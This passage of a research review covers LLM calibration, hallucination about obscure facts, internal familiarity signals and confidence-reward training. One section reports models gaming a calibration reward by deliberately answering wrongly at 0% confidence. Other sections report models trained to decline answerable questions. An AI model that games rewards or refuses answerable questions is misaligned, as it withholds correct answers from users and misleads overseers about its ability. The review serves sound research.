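|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 61 | 43 / 52 | 71 / 73 | 46 / 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 42 | 5 / 28 | 50 / 51 | 18 / 30 |
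| Grok 4 | 49 / 36 | 2 / 21 | 49 / 51 | 22 / 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 34 | 7 / 14 | 46 / 47 | 14 / 17 |

When the questions did not state the scoring, the check reduced every model's accuracy. For GPT-5, it cut right answers from 49% to 42% and wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about four wrong answers for every right answer it lost.

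When the scoring rule was stated, the check improved every result in the table. When the rule had no penalty for wrong answers, abstaining would have been pointless, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. The gains in the no-penalty column therefore show that a method can adapt to stated rules, not that abstaining improves accuracy.

Stating a penalty of 1 also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, with one exception. So instructions alone can reduce guessing somewhat.

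But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the instructions stated the rules, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. With a penalty of 9, a model scores below zero if more than 10% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right, and answered only when that chance exceeded 90%, would score above zero on average.

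Changing the incentives at test time was therefore not enough. Training could still be the cause of the overconfidence, because a model trained to guess may keep guessing when a prompt gives it a new rule. But the scores would also be negative if the models followed the rule and misjudged their chances of being right.

The check raised the models' scores at the higher penalties too, using only their own answers and judgments, which is some evidence that the models had useful information they weren't applying. Models might need training under a range of penalties to use that information better, but Kalai and colleagues did not try this. Such training would also have to work when nobody states a penalty, since, as they note, users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers.

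## Whether models can tell internally what they do not know

The tests by Kalai and colleagues suggested that models have useful information about their likely errors that they don't fully use. Training can teach a model to report ignorance only if something inside the model differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Without such a difference, a model trained to say "I don't know" would say it more or less at random. Researchers have looked for this difference in the numbers a model computes before it answers.

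### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. They might record activations from 1,000 questions the model gets right and 1,000 it gets wrong, train the probe to separate the two groups, then test it on new questions. A high AUROC on the new questions means the activations contain information about which answers are wrong.

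A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change an activation while the model runs and observe the effect on its output. If strengthening an activation pattern makes the model decline questions it normally answers, that pattern helps cause the model to decline.

Interventions are easier to interpret when the pattern has a recognisable meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might be active only on text about a particular sport.

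### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to whether a model knows about an entity. They asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

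Across four types of entity, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One was active on LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and on "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known names from unknown ones across all four types were in the model's middle layers.

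The researchers then strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model declined almost all of 100 sampled questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model so it could not produce this feature, it refused much less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

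These features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining had apparently already produced a signal of familiarity, which post-training then linked to refusal. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also made the parts of the model that normally collect facts about an entity attend less to its name, even when the model knew the entity.

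Anthropic worked out more of the sequence in its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of its Transformer Circuits Thread. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without any chat formatting, the model continued with pickleball. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The study explains the difference as follows:

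- The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
- Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default, and they too seem to be active whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them.
- A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features.
- The "known" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

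Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be very strong to have a notable effect. Anthropic's researchers conclude they found only part of the mechanism.

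### A familiar name with an unfamiliar detail

Through this mechanism, a model can answer a question because it recognises a name, even when it doesn't know the answer. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several "known answer" features were active for the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and substantially suppressing them led the model to decline. This may cause the pattern that Ni and colleagues suspected, in which a familiar name raises a model's confidence in an answer it doesn't know.

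The same failure could be common in specialist subjects, where questions about obscure details often use familiar words. A question about a rare drug interaction may name two widely used drugs, and a question about a minor court ruling may cite a famous statute. The familiar terms could then switch off a refusal even if the model had never encountered the interaction or the ruling. This extrapolates from Anthropic's examples, which all concern people. Jung and Gonen provide some behavioural support. They combined real medical words into invented terms, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis", and models often explained what these terms meant. But Jung and Gonen didn't examine activations, and the models may simply have accepted the premise that the terms existed.

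Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether probes can catch errors of this kind. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements, then blocked information from the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. If it changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated, meaning the model had drawn on something it had learned about the subject. For example, a model might give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago because the two names often appear together. They classed the other errors as unassociated. An example is naming Portland as the birthplace of someone the model has no information about.

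The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Answer probability and popularity detected associated errors no better than chance, and the probes did only moderately better. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and carry little information about whether the answer is true. The probes scored high on unassociated errors, but the number of people who read a subject's Wikipedia page predicts those errors almost as well, so the probes may largely be measuring fame.

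### Whether the signal holds for obscure subjects

Most errors about obscure subjects are unassociated errors, which probes detect well. In the least popular of three groups of subjects, 94% of Llama 3's answers were unassociated errors, 1% were associated errors and 5% were correct. In the most popular group, the figures were 34%, 14% and 52%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. A model usually has a signal available when the subject is obscure, but errors are harder to detect when the question is obscure and the subject is familiar.

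A signal that works only on invented names might be detecting odd spelling, so real but obscure names provide another test. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish-language models with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each type. Simple measures of how concentrated a model's activations were, taken before it began to answer, separated famous names from real but obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96.

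The signal also transferred between subjects. Probes trained to tell famous names from invented ones in one category had an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model, when tested on the other categories. The only large drops involved cities, whose questions began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When questions about cities and writers used the same wording, probes trained on writers separated famous cities from invented ones almost perfectly, though probes trained on cities still did somewhat worse on writers.

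Despite this signal, the Polish models declined only twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes. This result supports the view that overconfidence is partly a failure to use available information. It also suggests that developers have to train the refusal mechanism found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

However, recognising a name is much easier than knowing facts about the person. The smallest Polish model could tell famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet under strict grading it answered reliably about none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest model answered reliably about 19. Under lenient grading, which tolerated harmless omissions, the figures were 6 and 33. The small models often identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

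Telling right answers from wrong ones about the famous athletes was also harder than telling famous names from invented ones. The best probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but results were inconsistent across models. Answer consistency over five samples reached at most 0.87. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar contrast in an older Gemma model, where the best single feature for predicting wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.73.

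Neither study covers entities that a model partly knows, where graded confidence matters most. Brzezinka compared very famous names with very obscure ones, and Ferrando and colleagues discarded partly known entities. One behavioural result suggests that models are also worse at checking their own statements when they know less. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), models caught a larger share of false statements where they also answered more questions correctly.

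There is even less evidence about the internals of current models. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of most commercial models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is several generations old. For newer models, researchers mostly have to use the answers to infer what a model has stored.

### Facts stored but not recalled

A model can answer wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

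In this study, a fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it without that text. Two of the questions reversed the direction of the source. For example, if an article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reverse question asks which band played its first gig there.

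GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's percentages for facts from the most-read and least-read fifths of pages. The last row adds the reported gains from reasoning to the row above it.

| | Most-read pages | Least-read pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5 | 94.5 |
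| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9 | 83.4 |

Popularity affected storage by 5 points and recall by 21 points. When reasoning models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

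These results weaken the argument that limited memory explains most errors on moderately obscure facts. They don't show that models have stored nearly everything, because even the least-read fifth of these subjects have their own Wikipedia pages. Reasoning can't retrieve a fact that the training text never mentioned, such as a stranger's birthday. The introductory text may also have helped the models infer some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

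"I don't know" is the right response when a model never stored a fact, but if it stored the fact and can't recall it directly, reasoning for longer may work better. Calderon and colleagues note that a model would need to detect when direct recall is insufficient. They measured accuracy but did not test whether the models' confidence fell when recall failed.

### Correct answers that a model does not give

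Researchers can sometimes find traces of the correct answer in a model's activations when the model gives a wrong one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight open models on 500 questions each from PopQA. They counted the first token of the correct answer as readable in a model's middle layers if it scored higher than up to eight answers to other questions of the same type.

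A probe trained on the model's activations could identify the correct token in 27–31% of wrong answers, depending on the model. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10–15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine options. Two other methods of reading the activations also found correct tokens, but all three agreed on only 10–16% of wrong answers. The activations therefore sometimes contain relevant information when the answer is wrong, though the share of such cases depends on the method.

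The researchers then strengthened the correct token at the model's final step, to the level typical of its successful answers. This put the token first in 83–92% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31–38%. The intervention can't serve as a remedy because it requires knowing the correct answer. It also worked no better on readable failures than on others, so its success is not evidence that the model had the answer.

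Changing the format of a question gives better evidence that models have knowledge they fail to recall. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 questions per model that the model answered correctly in one format but not in another. Copying activations from the successful run into the failed one restored the correct first token in 56–89% of cases, while activations from a different question did so in at most 12%. They corrected a processing error in an earlier version of the study and withdrew its claim that models fall into distinct groups by the cause of their failures.

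### Training a model to act on the signal

Cheang and colleagues tested whether training could teach a model to use an internal signal to decide when to refuse. They trained Llama 3 8B to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It therefore treated associated errors much like correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions that had produced such errors.

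This resembles Guo and Li's prediction that some errors will get the same score as facts, although the cause here may be a misleading association rather than limited memory.

If such training produced these refusal rates in every popularity group, then out of 100 questions about the least popular subjects, wrong answers would fall from 95 to about 18, and right answers from 5 to between 3 and 4. Only about 17% of the remaining answers would be right, compared with about 69% for the most popular subjects. The model would therefore still need to express much less confidence in its answers about obscure subjects.

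## Whether trained confidence carries over to unfamiliar subjects

Developers can't train a model on every obscure subject, because there are too many and reliable answers are scarce. Better training can therefore narrow the calibration gap only if a model that learns to express doubt about some subjects also expresses it about others, which researchers call transfer. Cheang and colleagues taught Llama 3 to decline questions it would get wrong, but they tested it on new questions of the same kinds as the training questions.

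A subject can be new to this training without being obscure. Philosophy is covered in thousands of books, but a model that has practised stating its confidence only on mathematics problems hasn't practised doing so on philosophy questions. In the most relevant tests, researchers train a model on one subject and then ask it about little-known details, like those in many SimpleQA and PopQA questions.

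### A reward for honest confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so they gain nothing by expressing doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for poor calibration and named the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, then gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give the reward as

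reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average score for this answer is highest, at p², when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. If p is 0.3, stating 0.9 scores −0.27 on average, while stating 0.3 scores 0.09. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday and states 90% confidence loses about 0.8 points on average, but it would lose nothing for the same guess under right-or-wrong grading.

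The formula also rewards accuracy. Because p² rises with p, an honest model earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Puri and colleagues note that Damani and colleagues proved both properties for a class of proper scoring rules.

The RLCR reward is closely related to the exams with penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If a wrong answer on such an exam carries a penalty of t/(1 − t), answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. Suppose a model takes the exam at every threshold t from 0 to 1 and answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that the model maximises any weighted average of its scores by stating its confidence honestly, as long as every threshold has some weight. Giving threshold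 t a weight of 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore amounts to training under a full range of penalties, which Kalai and colleagues did not try.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses log-loss, another proper scoring rule. It treats the model's answers as fixed and rewards only the stated confidence q, giving ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, with a limit on how negative the reward can become. The model again does best on average by stating p, its actual chance of being right. If p is 0.3, stating 0.9 earns an average of −1.64, while stating 0.3 earns −0.61. Log-loss penalizes near-certain errors more heavily than the Brier score does, with a wrong answer at 99% confidence losing 4.6 points instead of 0.98.

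### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A reward for calibration can backfire if the model also chooses its answers. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence loses 0.21 points on average. It could lose nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with only this penalty on four sets of questions, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all of them.

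Adding a reward for correctness prevents the problem only if that reward is large enough. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that reports its true chance p of being correct scores p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The model then scores best by giving up on every question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly, which could be most questions on obscure subjects.

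Tan and colleagues saw this on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with source documents. They removed two documents at random, so the model sometimes had to answer from memory. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy in percent after training with each reward.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
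| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The model trained with the doubled penalty gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than the model trained for correctness alone. In some cases it replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 to questions it could have answered, which can be mistaken for honest abstention. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems, so reward hacking depends on the data as well as the reward formula.

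Rewards that avoid this flaw can still push a model's confidence up or down. Tan and colleagues designed some that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence and others that do the reverse, and the models' confidence mostly shifted as expected from the formulas. A developer worried about overconfidence on obscure subjects might choose a reward that favours underconfidence, but Tan and colleagues did not test whether the shift carries over to subjects outside the training set.

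### Training on mathematics, testing on obscure facts

Several later teams trained models with RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and newer methods, which allows a comparison under equal conditions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on mathematics problems, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets covering general knowledge, reading and reasoning, including PopQA. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) in percent, so 64.1 corresponds to 0.641.

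| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 34.4 | 46.9 | 64.1 |
| Correctness only | 31.5 | 51.5 | 72.0 |
| RLCR | 14.5 | 31.2 | 47.9 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 16.9 | 24.0 | 36.2 |

Training for correctness alone slightly improved calibration in mathematics but worsened it elsewhere. On PopQA, it raised calibration error by 8 points without much change in accuracy, which supports the view that ordinary training rewards contribute to overconfidence about obscure facts.

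Both calibration rewards improved calibration on PopQA, although neither model had practised on factual questions. But the models would still sound far too confident to someone asking about an obscure entity. They answered only about 21% of PopQA questions correctly. Assuming they were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average stated confidence was about 85% before training, 69% after RLCR and 58% after Rewarding Doubt.

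*CALIBER* reports a larger improvement with a method of the same name. The model gives its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The first figure should match how often it succeeds over several attempts at the question, and the second should match whether this answer is right. The researchers trained two Cohere models on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested the second figure on other subjects, including TriviaQA, which covers general trivia, and SimpleQA. The table gives ECE in percent, including for the researchers' own version of RLCR.

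| Model and training | Mathematics | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 20.8 | 27.6 | 72.0 |
| 7B, correctness only | 21.1 | 31.7 | 78.9 |
| 7B, RLCR | 9.2 | 16.1 | 54.6 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 2.8 | 8.2 | 29.6 |
| 30B, before | 13.7 | 29.8 | 88.7 |
| 30B, correctness only | 16.2 | 41.8 | 94.2 |
| 30B, RLCR | 2.9 | 14.4 | 43.7 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 2.2 | 11.1 | 39.9 |

Before training, the 7B model's calibration error was 44 points higher on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA; after CALIBER, it was 21 points higher. For the 30B model, the difference fell from 59 points to 29. Training on mathematics therefore roughly halved the gap between these two sets of factual questions. However, SimpleQA's questions are harder as well as more obscure, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to obscurity alone.

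The remaining error is also large for a model with such low accuracy. The 7B model answered about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and its Brier score fell from 0.585 to 0.163. A model that stated 5% confidence for every question would score about 0.05, but it would have to predict its own low accuracy, and mathematics training probably provides little practice at that. The CALIBER model was right 78% of the time on the mathematics test, so such low confidence was rarely warranted there.

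Good results on the training subject do not guarantee good transfer. A further CALIBER experiment swapped the two targets, so the first confidence figure had to match the single answer and the second the share of successful attempts. With the swapped targets, the 7B model was just as well calibrated on mathematics (an ECE of 2.4%, compared with 2.8%), but its error on SimpleQA rose from 29.6% to 52.9%. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have had no reason to prefer the original targets, which transferred better.

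A model's calibration error can fall without the model getting much better at telling which of its answers are right. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) also retrained RLCR on mathematics and averaged its results over six other sets of questions, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 49% to 20%, but AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 34% to 22% and AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.66. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore came from lower confidence in general. In the CALIBER tests, AUROC on SimpleQA improved somewhat more, from 0.59 to 0.67 for the 7B model.

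Lee and Lee's own method has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. It reduced ECE on the other subjects to 16% for Qwen2.5-7B and 17% for Qwen3-8B. AUROC was still 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B but reached 0.69 for Qwen3-8B.

### Why stated confidence stays high

The formulas reward a model most for stating its confidence honestly, so a model that remains overconfident has failed to find the best policy. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to the confidence levels models state before the training. They sampled ten responses to each mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and they gave wrong answers much the same high confidence as right ones.

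Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the answers a model gives during training, so a model that never says "20%" about an obscure fact is never rewarded for it, even if that answer would score higher. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that chooses among a fixed list of confidence values. The training signal for each value shrinks in proportion as the model states it less often. If the model says 95% in 98 out of 100 cases, the combined signal for all values is at most 0.04, however wrong 95% is.

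Training with RLCR reduced calibration error, but the model stated fewer than 5.3 different confidence levels on average across eight attempts at a question. Even within mathematics, its confidence responded weakly to difficulty. Accuracy was 39 points lower on one set of problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning the model on a wider range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each mathematics question and scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. An answer's target confidence was the average of its own score and the share of the 50 answers that were right. If 30 of the 50 were right, a right answer had a target of 0.8 and a wrong one a target of 0.3. They then chose the same number of examples for each target value. The model learned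 reasoning only from the right answers, but learned confidence from all of them.

With this preparation, RLCR's average error on the other subjects fell from 31.2% to 18.2%, and its error on PopQA fell from 47.9% to 32.2%. The model was more likely to state low confidence about obscure subjects, but it was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC on PopQA was about 0.77 with and without the preparation.

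### Training on facts, testing on arithmetic

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a model on factual questions, but with a different target. Instead of rewarding it for predicting whether an answer was right, they rewarded it for predicting how much its answers would vary. The method has three steps:

- Sample several answers to each training question, convert them to numbers that represent their meaning, and compute an entropy, which is higher when the meanings are more spread out.
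- Use questions with known answers to convert each entropy value into a probability that the model is wrong.
- Reward the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability. Any figure within 5 percentage points earns the full reward.

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to estimate in one response what would otherwise take many samples to measure. They used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. On held-out questions from the same two sets, the model's ECE fell from 41.99% to 7.2%, compared with 15.70% for a model they trained with a Brier reward. The two models were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.83.

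The study's only test on another subject was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The method cut the error from 32.22% to 3.15%, while the Brier reward left it at 33.28%. This is good evidence of transfer between two very different tasks, but it is weak evidence about obscure facts, because a question about an obscure person depends on whether the model has stored a particular fact, while a mathematics problem contains the information needed to solve it. The study also covers only one model.

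The Brier reward failed here but partly succeeded in the studies that trained on mathematics and tested on facts. Differences in models and training methods could explain this. What a model learns to predict could also matter, because it can estimate how much its answers vary on any subject but may have to learn from examples how accurate it is on a given one.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency far from it

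In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this idea by asking what trained confidence actually measures. They used ten open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, all small enough to train on a single graphics processor. The models answered multiple-choice questions, about 10,000 on academic subjects, 100,000 on medicine and 100,000 on arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions each had 4-option and 10-option versions, which made five datasets in total.

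The researchers split each dataset by topic. If ophthalmology was in the test set, for example, no ophthalmology question appeared in training. About 90% of the questions went into training, and they chose the split so that the models were about equally accurate on both parts.

Each model estimated its chance of success before answering. The researchers trained a small set of added parameters and a probe that computed a single number from the model's final layer. The training minimised the squared difference between this number and the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The researchers repeated the training five times for every combination of model and dataset.

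Before training, Yax and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence in words. Across the test topics, this stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with the probability of the correct option, so it was practically useless. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model and dataset. Some of this gain may come from reading confidence with a probe instead of asking for it, because they introduced the probe and the training together.

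A correlation of 0.73 on topics absent from training looks like strong evidence of transfer. But Yax and colleagues then compared trained confidence with answer consistency, which they calculated from the model's probabilities for the options:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / ln(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option a probability of 100%. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the 97% option is right. Its probability of answering correctly is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong. The two measures are close when a model is usually right but can differ greatly when it repeats the same mistake.

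On medical topics absent from training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with how consistently it chose the same answer (0.94) than with how accurate it was (0.81). The model was well calibrated on questions it reliably got right, but far too confident on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, even on the many questions where its real chance of success was close to zero. Most of the other models behaved similarly on the medical and academic questions.

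The arithmetic results were the opposite. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on the 4-option version correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the arithmetic topics. The test problems belonged to a separate category, but the training set contained other easy calculations and harder problems that used the same operation. The training sets for ophthalmology and philosophy contained no topics so closely related to them.

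To check this explanation, they first tested each model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic had confidence that followed accuracy on arithmetic questions, but followed consistency on academic and medical ones. Models trained on academic or medical questions had confidence that followed consistency on all five datasets. They then measured how similar each of the 38,581 test questions was to its 100 nearest training questions. The further a question was from the training data, the closer the model's confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

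Models also learned to report their consistency early in training and to predict their accuracy later. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it could still report consistency but mostly failed to predict accuracy. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect its own consistency directly on any subject, but has to learn from examples how often it is right about a particular subject, such as ophthalmology. An outside observer could learn the same thing by watching the model answer questions.

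When a model has no information about a question, it should divide its probability among the options, so a confidence signal that tracks consistency will be low. This probably happens with most of the unassociated errors that Cheang and colleagues found in Llama 3's answers about the least popular subjects. Associated errors, which a model may repeat consistently, would be more likely to get high confidence. If so, trained confidence should work better on completely obscure subjects than on obscure details of familiar ones.

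Consistency is also a less useful signal if rewards for right answers have already trained a model to give the same answer every time. A model that had learned to report its consistency as its confidence would then report near-certainty.

Yax and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions without letting them reason first. They note that larger models, open-ended answers and reasoning could give different results. They also measured how far the questions were from the confidence training, not how rare their subjects were in the pretraining text. Listing the options may have made the task easier, as it did in Chhikara's tests.

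### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

A simpler approach trains a model on examples of abstention, without numerical confidence scores. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared a model's answers with the correct ones, then fine-tuned it to say it was sure where they matched and unsure where they didn't. They report that the ability to refuse carried over to tasks outside the training data.

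The choice of examples matters because ordinary fine-tuning can teach the opposite habit. People who write example conversations usually include facts they know, some of which the model may not have learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples more slowly than examples consistent with what it had already learned. As it learned them, it hallucinated more about other facts. One explanation is that such examples train the model to state details unsupported by anything it has learned.

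Kang, Wallace and colleagues found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble those in its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. The model guesses if those examples give specific answers, and tends to abstain if they say "I don't know". If this account is right, developers could reduce false details about obscure subjects without covering each subject, as long as they label the examples according to what the model knows, not what the writer knows.

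Later experiments show that such training can also make a model doubt too much. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training, for instance, made Llama 3 decline some questions it had previously answered correctly. Wang and colleagues' preparatory stage had a similar side effect when they used it without reinforcement learning. It cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error on PopQA from 64.1% to 25.7%, a bigger reduction than RLCR achieved, but the model's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.64, so its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

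The same stage also lowered confidence on questions the model usually answered correctly. On GSM8K, the model was right about 95% of the time both before and after the fine-tuning, but its calibration error rose from 3% to 31%. At that accuracy, it could be overconfident by at most about 5 points, so nearly all of the error was underconfidence. When Wang and colleagues added RLCR, calibration error on GSM8K fell to 3% and AUROC on PopQA recovered to 0.77, but calibration error on PopQA rose to 32%.

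## Whether larger and newer models have narrowed the gap

Most of the training experiments described so far used small open models. Commercial models are far larger, and developers replace them every few months, so the calibration gap could have narrowed without anyone adopting these methods. A newer model might answer more obscure questions correctly, decline to answer more often when it lacks the facts, or express confidence that better matches its accuracy. Each change would reduce confident errors, but a single score may not show which one occurred.

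### Knowing more, declining more and sounding less sure

Suppose we ask a model 100 obscure questions. It gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 30. The table compares it with two possible successors. The first has learned the answers to 20 of the questions the original declined. The second has learned nothing new, but declines 20 of the questions the original got wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of unknown questions answered wrongly | Share of answers that are right |
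|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 57% |
| Knows more | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 67% |
| Declines more | 40 | 10 | 50 | 17% | 80% |

The model that knows more gives the same 30 wrong answers as the original. But the share of unknown questions it answers wrongly rises from 50% to 75%, because it knows the answers to 20 questions that the original declined. A rise in this share therefore doesn't prove that a model has become more willing to guess.

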